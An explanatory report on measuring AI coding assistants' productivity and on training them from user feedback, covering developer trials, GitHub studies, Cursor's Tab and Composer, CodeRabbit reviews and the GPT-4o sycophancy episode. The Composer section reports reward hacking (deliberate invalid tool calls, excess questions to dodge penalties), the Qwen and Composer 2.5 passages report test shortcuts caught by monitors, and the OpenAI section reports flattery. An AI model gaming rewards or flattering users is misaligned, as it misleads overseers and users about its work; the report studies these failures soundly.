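Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%. According to the times they recorded for each task, AI had increased the time they needed by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI even after weeks of using it.

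The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Reviewing and cleaning up that code took about 9% of their time when AI was allowed. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why they thought it was faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence on this.

A later reanalysis, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), finds that the size of the slowdown depends on how the data are summarised. The same records show that AI made developers 19% slower by one measure and added 24% to their total hours by another. With a method designed for small samples, the interval for the 19% figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%. This just includes no effect, which weakens the evidence for a slowdown, but the developers' own estimate of a 20% saving is still far outside the interval.

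The trial also tested tools that are now old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat that METR began in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

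These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The effect resembles non-response bias, since the people and tasks missing from the data were often those for which AI helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

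Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they again rely on self-assessment. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. People may use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard, and then count all the time the job would have taken by hand as time saved. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

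Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model, as RealHumanEval did. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, but nobody had to work without AI, and the researchers could measure the result without asking participants how helpful the model had been.

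### More code and fewer extra releases

Finishing a task sooner doesn't necessarily mean delivering better software, or more of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

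The increase was smaller at each step towards a finished product. Completion raised lines of code by 228%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 36%, and releases by 10%. Agents that worked alongside the developer raised lines by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases by 20%. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool made 180% more commits, but the overall increase in releases was only 30%.

The last two percentages cover slightly different sets of tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore reflects the other two kinds of tool, whose effects multiply to about 32% (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Those two kinds increased commits by about 140%, still far more than they increased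 releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows how strong the limit is. If code c and human effort h have equal weight, output is

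output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If both start at 1, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by about 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The study was not randomised, and developers may adopt an AI tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more productive than it is. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on non-AI coding tools. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since one may contain far more new work than another, and the researchers had little information about quality.

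New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

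## Training on developers' behaviour at Cursor

When a company trains a model on acceptances, any flaw in that measure can shape the model's behaviour. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has trained first its completion tool and then its agent, Composer, on what its users do. It has published results for both, along with two cases in which the training went wrong. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has since bought the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

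### A reward with a threshold

Cursor's completion tool, Tab, predicts the developer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. Sometimes the code doesn't indicate what the developer will do next, so even a very good model could only guess. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trained Tab to show no suggestion in such cases.

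Copilot had handled the same problem with a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor changed the completion model itself, using reinforcement learning. The model's choices are partly random, so it does different things in similar situations, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely.

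In a simplified version of Cursor's formula, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is above zero only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. At 40%, the average reward is 0.15, so the model does better by showing the suggestion. At 10%, it is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. A model that maximises this reward shows suggestions only when p is above 25%, so Cursor doesn't need a separate program to estimate p.

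More generally, a reward of A for an acceptance and a penalty of B for a rejection put the threshold at B/(A + B). A threshold of 25% therefore implies that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. That would be right if, for example, an accepted suggestion saved six seconds and a rejected one wasted two. If a rejected one wasted only one second, the threshold should be about 14%. Logs of acceptances and rejections don't contain these times, so the company has to estimate them or choose a threshold by judgement.

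The simplified reward also has the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues identified in acceptance rate. Splitting every suggestion in half would turn 30 acceptances and 70 rejections into 60 and 70, raising the total reward from 5 to 27.5 for the same code. Jackson and colleagues say the reward they actually use is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size and Tab's ability to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there, but they don't give the formula.

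### Why old logs are not enough

To improve the model, Cursor needs to know how a small change to its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would change the average reward. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the answer:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

θ stands for the parameters, J for the average reward, s for the code in the editor, and a for the model's action. π is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward for it. For each logged action, training calculates which change to the parameters would make the action more likely, then moves them in that direction if the reward was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative.

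E averages over the actions of the model that Cursor is training, so after one update the existing log describes the previous version. Suppose the old model usually completed a certain loop in a way that developers rejected, and the updated model usually completes it differently. The old log contains few reactions to the new completion, and training on it again would mostly discourage the old one, which the model now rarely produces.

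Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collects their reactions before the next update. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrive during each round, although many don't lead to a visible suggestion.

Even fresh data covers only the suggestions that developers see. If Tab stops making suggestions in some situation, the logs can't show whether developers would now welcome them. If Tab is wrong to stop, training can correct it only when Tab still makes occasional suggestions there.

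### About as many acceptances from fewer suggestions

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Cursor doesn't give the original acceptance rate, so the table assumes 25% for illustration.

| | Previous model | New model |
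|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 25 | 25 |
| Rejected | 75 | 54 |

In this example, developers accept about as many suggestions as before but see 28% fewer unwanted ones, so the measured gain is fewer interruptions. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think Tab was supplying 28% more useful code. GitHub's November 2025 model for next edit suggestions produced a similar pattern.

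Fewer interruptions may be valuable, since checking suggestions takes developers' time. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the accepted suggestions were, how much of the code survived or whether developers finished sooner. They also trained the model to make suggestions that developers would accept, so a higher acceptance rate shows that the training worked as designed but is weaker evidence that it helped developers.

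### Training on what developers eventually write

A rejection shows that the developer didn't want a suggestion, but not what they wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses to work out what the developer wanted from its completion tool.

1. The system records the code just before and just after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion.
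2. It follows what appears between those two pieces of code, whether the developer types it or accepts it from the tool.
3. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system saves whatever is in the gap.
4. A language model cuts this text down to the part that would have made a sensible single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe code.
5. The completion model learns to produce the remaining text.

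Over five months, as the team refined this process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but the share of all code that came from the tool rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the number and length of suggestions and the total amount of code had stayed the same, that rise in acceptance would have taken the share to about 49%. The improved model therefore probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, and the rise in its acceptance rate again overstates the gain in useful code.

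The training data also included cases in which the model should make no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, one such case for every ten others worked best. With a larger share, the model made suggestions too rarely.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a developer leaves behind may be a quick workaround. Similarly, if a developer accepts a wrong suggestion without noticing the error, the method treats the wrong code as the correct answer and trains the model to repeat it.

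### Rewards from Composer's users

Composer edits files and runs commands, so Cursor can't judge it by a single press of Tab. Companies usually train such agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a software project and an automatic check scores the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on sessions with real users.

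Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards. The company then updates the model, tests it on a set of tasks to catch any serious decline, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

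Cursor has not published the full reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2 research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output.

Cursor checked the method with an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving some users the updated model and others the earlier one.

| Measure | Change |
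|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If the changes are relative and users previously complained after 10% of answers, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or three fewer complaints per 1,000 answers. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to remain to count as persistent.

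The improvements may also not be independent, since people who wait less may complain less even if the code is no better. If Cursor used persistence and follow-up messages in both the reward and the test, the results show that training improved the measures it optimised, but not that developers got better software.

### Two exploits that avoided a bad score

Composer uses tools, such as commands for reading a file or running a program. A tool call is invalid if, for instance, it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

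Suppose Composer succeeds at one in five attempts at a certain kind of task, and gets a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A normal attempt then gets −0.6 on average, so training makes it less likely. An attempt with a broken call also fails, but it is left out of the training data, so it gets no penalty. As other responses to hard tasks become less likely, broken calls make up a larger share of the responses. Jackson and colleagues call these broken calls deliberate, but this process could produce them even if the model planned nothing.

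The cause resembles non-response bias, because the discarded examples included a disproportionate number of failures. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer began asking users clarifying questions in place of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and a bad edit could be penalised, but a question left no edit to penalise. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, so the exploit was hard to distinguish from good judgement. However, the reward formula had no point at which further questions became less rewarding. Without a correction, Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the formula until the rate stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

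Cursor deliberately set Tab's reward to zero for showing nothing, because a suggestion can disrupt developers, who can keep typing without one. Composer's users, however, have asked for something, so doing nothing is often a failure, and both exploits let the agent avoid the penalty for it.

The questions could also have improved the measures that Cursor reports. Suppose Composer makes one edit for each of 100 requests. Of the 60 requests that are easy, 95% of the edits persist, and of the 40 that are hard, half do, so 77 edits persist overall. If Composer asks a question instead of editing on ten of the hard requests, 72 of 90 edits persist. The persistence rate rises from 77% to 80%, although developers have five fewer lasting edits. Cursor's A/B results would be more informative if they included the number of edits.

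### Which faults users notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step in collecting and scoring the data may contain a flaw. But they argue that such exploits are easier to detect than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score and no one objects. Real users will object if their work isn't done, and their objections help reveal the flaw.

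This works only if users notice the fault and the company records their reaction as a bad result. Users surely notice when an agent fails to complete a task or keeps asking questions, but both exploits spread because the failed tasks never entered the data and the questions were not penalised. Users' annoyance did not affect the reward enough to stop the excess questions, which Cursor detected by tracking how often Composer edited code.

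The argument is weaker still for faults that users miss. A security hole or a poorly written test may stay in the code for months without a complaint, and meanwhile the edit counts as a success. Potts and Sudhof's study of ChatGPT suggests that faults often go without complaint. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that users notice only one time in five, and that the reward is −1 if they notice and 1 if they don't. The shortcut's average reward is 0.6. An honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails obviously averages only 0.4, so training would favour the shortcut.

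Simulations also don't have to rely on a single score. When the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model on programming tasks with automatic tests, the model sometimes passed improperly, for example by finding the original fix online. *The Verification Horizon* reports that on three benchmarks, an average of 28.6% of attempts passed the tests and used a suspicious shortcut. After the team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts, that share fell to 0.6%, while the share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures count only the shortcuts that the monitor recognised.

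Cursor uses monitoring in its own simulations too. In one training task for a later model, the agent had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. The agent used a leftover cache file to work out how the missing function had been defined, and Cursor's monitoring tools caught this, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Live users can therefore usefully supplement monitoring, especially for faults that nobody thought to look for, but they can't replace it.

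### Longer tasks, rarer feedback

Most exchanges with Composer are short, and Cursor typically gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and get feedback from the user only every few hours. That feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A complete result is closer to what the user cares about, since a promising first edit can still lead to a feature that doesn't work.

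A verdict that covers hundreds of steps is harder to learn from, however, because training has to determine which of them helped, a problem known as credit assignment. If an agent tries to use a missing tool once in a run with hundreds of other calls, the mistake has almost no effect on the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It calculated how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next output, then trained the model to produce those new probabilities without the hint.

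*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message in a similar way. For each word of an answer, the method calculates

log P(word | request, next message) − log P(word | request)

with both probabilities also depending on the earlier words of the answer. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. Once the model has the complaint, "yes" is still a likely start to the answer, but the rest of the sentence should become less likely. Training can then discourage the unwanted words without discouraging the correct one.

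Users also rarely give feedback on more than one attempt at the same task. In a simulation, a company can have the model try a task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the four failures probably reflect bad choices by the model. A single failure in live use might mean either that the model did badly or that the task was nearly impossible. In the podcast interview published by Sequoia Capital, Cassano added that people won't use a poor model long enough to give feedback, so live training can only improve a model that is already good.

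In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that learning from one attempt per task can leave better approaches untried. They propose that the model make further attempts from a saved copy of the task and score them itself, using the user's feedback on the original attempt as a reference point. The extra attempts help only if their value outweighs the errors in the model's scores.

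Cassano expects that longer tasks will also require more than the current few hours between model updates, because Cursor must wait for users to see the results.

Two of Cursor's more recent announcements don't mention rewards from live users. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, about a model released with SpaceXAI in July 2026, says that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' work with agents. But the reinforcement learning it describes took place in specially built environments, and so did the reinforcement learning described a month later in *Introducing Grok 4.6*.

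### Testing feedback-trained models on independent tasks

Cursor's published results are based on users' behaviour. The Qwen team's check is more independent because the team trained models on developers' reactions and then tested them on separate programming tasks.

The data came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 exchanges by the engineer's reaction. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of reactions were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. Complaints outnumbered praise by about 6 to 1, close to the ratio in Cider Chat. The labels also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since an engineer may complain even when the assistant followed the instructions correctly.

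The team compared three ways of training on these conversations. The first taught the model to imitate all the assistant's responses equally. The second gave slightly more weight to praised responses and less to criticised ones. The third, called Span-KTO, made praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the model from before training. It still taught the model to imitate neutral responses.

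Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for the one trained with plain imitation. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. These scores don't come from users' reactions, so they are good evidence that the reactions contain information about how to write working code.

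Plain imitation is a fairly weak baseline, because it teaches the model to repeat answers that engineers had rejected. But when the team gave criticised responses no weight, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. An agent's response may contain many sensible steps and one mistake, so a complaint about the result is poor evidence against each step.

*The Verification Horizon* argues against training a separate "reward model" to predict users' approval and then training the assistant to score well on it. Such a model is a fixed, simplified version of what users want, and a stronger assistant can exploit its inaccuracies. The team's own method also uses a language model to interpret users' reactions, so it reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

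### Thumbs ratings as a reward in ChatGPT

Explicit ratings are at least meant to express an opinion, but they are rare, so a company that trains on them usually has to predict the ratings that people didn't give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) does this with "love" reactions to a chat assistant's answers. A reward model learns to predict the probability that an answer receives the reaction, from data in which answers that received it count as 1 and all others as 0. This treats a satisfied user who clicks nothing the same as a dissatisfied one. The model therefore learns which answers prompt people to click, which may favour warmth over accuracy. The method also uses separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which can counteract that effect if they have enough weight.

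OpenAI had trouble with this balance in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. But the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

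An added reward can outweigh the main one and change which answer training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.3 higher on the ratings. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest answer scores 0.05 higher overall, but if they count equally, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

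OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A November 2025 New York Times investigation casts doubt on whether that would be enough. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). According to a summary by The Decoder, a version of the update called "HH" won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, said its testers had not explicitly raised sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style.

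If the newspaper's account is right, users both rated the flattering model higher and returned to it more often, so the agreement between the two measures was poor evidence of quality. Return visits cover a longer period than a click on a single answer, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, including those raised by testers, even when the A/B results look good.

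## Replies, adopted suggestions and silence after CodeRabbit reviews on GitHub

Open-source projects review code in public, so outside researchers can read an AI reviewer's comments and developers' replies. Developers can also explain in a reply why a comment was wrong or unwelcome, which they can't do with a click. Lin and colleagues used such replies to study CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer with more than 200,000 installations on GitHub. CodeRabbit draws on the pull request, the rest of the project's code, past issues and the output of conventional program checkers.

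### From 332,693 comments to 31,073 replies

The researchers found 21,959 public projects with pull requests in which someone had addressed CodeRabbit by its account name between its release in September 2023 and September 2025. They kept projects that used one of ten popular programming languages and had licences permitting reuse, then dropped any with 20 or fewer such pull requests, in case the developers had only been trying the tool out. In the 239 remaining projects, CodeRabbit had started 332,693 discussions about particular lines of code, and developers had replied in 31,073 of them, or 9.3%. The last filter favours projects whose developers talk to CodeRabbit, so the reply rate elsewhere is probably lower.

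One researcher grouped 297 of the comments by the developer's reply, a second checked the groups, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, labelled the same 297, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' (kappa 0.74). It then labelled the other 30,776.

A comment counted as accepted if the developer reported making the change, promised it in another pull request or opened an issue for it. It counted as discussed if the person replying brought in a colleague by name. The model was instructed to label everything else as rejected, including a reply that only asked CodeRabbit whether it was sure. Such questions are probably uncommon, since Cynthia and colleagues found only 12 in 470 discussions of comments by other AI reviewers.

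| Outcome | Comments | Share of comments with a reply | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% | 3.4% |
| Discussed | 2,276 | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Rejected | 17,500 | 56.3% | 5.3% |
| No reply | 301,620 | – | 90.7% |

A rejected comment was not necessarily wrong. The next table gives the developers' reasons.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Share of comments with a reply |
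|---|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% | 10.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| Someone had already dealt with the point | 4.7% | 2.6% |

In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a new function, and the developer replied that they did not plan to add any while the program was still a prototype. Lin and colleagues count such suggestions as valid but inconsistent with the developers' practices, and they classify 58% of rejected suggestions as invalid. That 58% includes suggestions outside the purpose of the pull request, some of which may have been correct. The clearest errors are comments about problems that did not exist, which make up about a quarter of the comments with a reply. In 43%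 of these, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was commenting on.

### What silence may mean

Accepted comments make up 3.4% of the total. If we know nothing about the silent cases, calculating the range as for AutoCommenter's ratings would give 3.4% to 94%.

As in Cider Chat, developers have less reason to write when they are satisfied. Someone who disagrees with a CodeRabbit comment may want to explain why to the other reviewers. CodeRabbit also stores developers' explanations and uses them in later reviews, so a reply may stop the same unwanted comment from recurring. These incentives would make replies more negative than developers' reactions in general. But developers who find the tool useless may stop reading its comments, so they don't reply either.

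Code changes provide some evidence about whether developers act on comments they don't answer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review discussions from 300 open-source projects. Sixteen AI reviewers, including CodeRabbit, started 155,397 of these discussions, and about 86% of those received no follow-up comment. When an AI reviewer commented on code written by a person, 24.5% of the discussions had no reply but led to a related change that remained in the merged code. About 28% of the unanswered comments were followed by a related change (24.5 ÷ 86).

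If the same were true of CodeRabbit's 301,620 unanswered comments, developers would have silently acted on about 85,000 of them, more than seven times as many as they accepted in writing. About 29% of all its comments would have led to a change. This estimate is rough, because the projects and most of the reviewers differ, and developers might have made some of the changes anyway. But it suggests that developers act on many comments without replying, even though most unanswered comments lead to no change.

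Of the discussions in which a person replied to the AI reviewer, 19.1% ended in a related change straight after that reply. This is consistent with people replying more readily when they disagree, although some of the other discussions continued and led to a change later.

A thread left open is also poor evidence of rejection. Cynthia and colleagues studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and found 15,652 that nobody had marked as resolved. Only 1,056 of these had a reply. The researchers read 470 of the discussions, and in 114 the developer had accepted the comment, often writing "Fixed" or "Done", without closing the thread.

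None of these records can show whether developers silently dismissed a comment or never read it. A company could identify some of the unread comments by logging which ones appeared on a developer's screen, though developers may not read every comment that appears.

### Counting suggestions that enter the code

AI reviewers often attach a ready-made edit to a comment. Zhong and colleagues counted how many of these suggestions developers adopted, which requires neither a reply nor a click. A suggestion had to pass three tests:

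1. A later commit in the same pull request changed the line to which the suggestion was attached.
2. The new code was more similar to the suggestion than to the original code.
3. The change was still there when the pull request was merged.

For the second test, the researchers broke each piece of code into a set of terms and calculated

similarity = terms in common ÷ terms in the larger set

By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers.

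The tests miss problems that developers fix in a different way from the one suggested. Suppose a reviewer suggests that a function check for an empty list, and the author instead changes code elsewhere so that the list is never empty. The problem is fixed, but the suggestion counts as unadopted because the line under the comment has not changed.

To find out how often this happens, Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem differently. If that share applied to all unadopted AI suggestions, developers would have dealt with about 37% of the problems raised (16.6% + 0.24 × 83.4%), more than double the adoption rate of 16.6%. The true figure could be well below that, because the sample excludes suggestions that drew no response, and developers may have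 ignored many of those.

Human reviewers' suggestions are undercounted in the same way. The same correction would raise their adoption rate from 56.5% to about 67%. With both rates corrected, the gap between human and AI reviewers would shrink from 40 percentage points to 30, so alternative fixes probably explain only part of it.

Human reviewers offered edits in 21% of the discussions they started, compared with 57% for AI reviewers. People may offer edits mainly when the right change is obvious. An author may also find it harder to ignore a colleague whose approval they need.

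Lin and colleagues defend using replies because developers sometimes promise to fix a problem in a later pull request, which a count of commits would miss. But developers may not keep these promises. For 11.2% of the unadopted suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no commit with the fix. Counting adopted suggestions therefore understates the number of fixes, but counting replies can overstate it.

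### Which comments lead to changes

A broader method is to check whether later changes addressed a comment in any way. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, did this for AI reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically after events such as the opening of a pull request. They compared each reviewed file at the time of the comment with the merged version. If the file had not changed, they counted the comment as not addressed. If it had, they used one language model to judge whether the comment made a specific request and another to judge whether the changes at least partly met that request.

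The researchers tested the method on 150 human-labelled comments, all on files that had later changed. It identified which comments had been addressed with about 91% accuracy. It can still miss a fix made in a different file or after the merge.

The human comments in the table come from the same projects and periods as the AI comments.

| Reviewer | Comments | File unchanged before the merge | Comments addressed |
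|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 97% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 84% | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 49% | 6.5% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 713 | 53% | 19.2% |
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 8% | 60.0% |

The 19.2% comes from an older, open-source CodeRabbit tool, so it is not an estimate for the current product. The percentages include comments that asked for nothing specific, such as praise or a summary of the code. Excluding those and a few unclear cases raises the rate to about 26% for CodeRabbit's tool and 79% for human reviewers.

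Sun and colleagues then looked for what distinguished addressed comments from the others. Among AI comments with a specific request, developers addressed 23% of those that consisted mostly of code but only 4% of those with no code. They also addressed a larger share of comments from the two tools that commented on particular lines than from the two that reviewed a whole file. For ChatGPT-CodeReview, the rate was 12.8% when a project ran the tool only on request and 6.8% when it ran automatically. Developers with up to 124 earlier commits in the project addressed 16% of the comments, while those with more than 1,000 addressed about 3%.

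These are associations, and several have other plausible explanations. People who request a review probably want to act on it, and a problem that a few lines of code can solve may be easier to fix anyway. The comparison of comments with and without code also pools four tools, so it partly reflects differences between the tools.

Cynthia and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern for ready-made edits. By their definition of usefulness, which mostly depends on whether someone closed the thread, 75.5% of comments with such an edit were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without. But a model using all the features they measured, including length, clarity and the kind of explanation, would rank a useful comment above an unaccepted one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the outcome must depend on things they did not measure, such as whether the comment was correct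 and what the team wanted.

### Differences between teams

In *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, an article on CodeRabbit's own website, Loker (2025) argues that ratings are a poor basis for training because a comment can suit one team and be wrong for another, so a model trained on every team's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns to write for an average team. The article promotes CodeRabbit's alternative, a feature called Learnings, which stores a developer's correction as a written instruction and applies it to later reviews for the same organisation, project or type of file. It presents no data comparing Learnings with training on ratings.

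The argument about averages is sound. Suppose 60 teams in 100 want a reminder whenever a function lacks error handling, and the other 40 do not. A model trained only on the pooled ratings may post the reminder for all 100, because most of the ratings favor it. Pooling replies or code changes would have the same effect. A company can avoid this by keeping each team's feedback separate, which it could also do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A written correction has the advantage of giving a reason, so it can apply to code that looks quite different from the original example.

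Loker also considers behaviour harder to manipulate than ratings, although Composer learned to avoid penalties in a reward based partly on behaviour.

Pooling can distort measurements as well as training. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 comments. One replies to 200 and accepts 40 of those, while the other replies to 20 and accepts 16. The first team's acceptance rate is 20% and the second's is 80%, but the pooled rate is 25% because the first team wrote most of the replies. Lin and colleagues do not report acceptance rates by project, so their 36.4% may also depend heavily on a few projects that reply often.

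Their results partly support Loker's view of teams. Deliberate design choices and matters of taste account for 42% of rejections, which may be hard to predict with a shared model. Most of the rest involve mistakes or redundant suggestions that no team would want.

Over the 25 months, the share of replies that rejected a comment fell by about half a percentage point a month. A rough calculation from the reported trends suggests that invalid suggestions fell from about 39% to 27% of comments with a reply, while rejections over design choices and taste stayed at about 23% or 24%. CodeRabbit therefore seems to have made fewer mistakes without getting better at matching developers' wishes, which is the purpose of Learnings. The researchers did not compare projects with and without Learnings, so this is only weak evidence against the feature. Learnings also depends on developers explaining themselves,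 and even in these projects they replied to fewer than one comment in ten.

Some rejections can still be predicted from data pooled across teams. Lin and colleagues trained small language models on the 30,776 comments that GPT-5.1 had labelled, then tested them on the 297 that people had labelled. The best model, given the comment and the code change, found 87% of the rejected comments (its recall), and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 76%.

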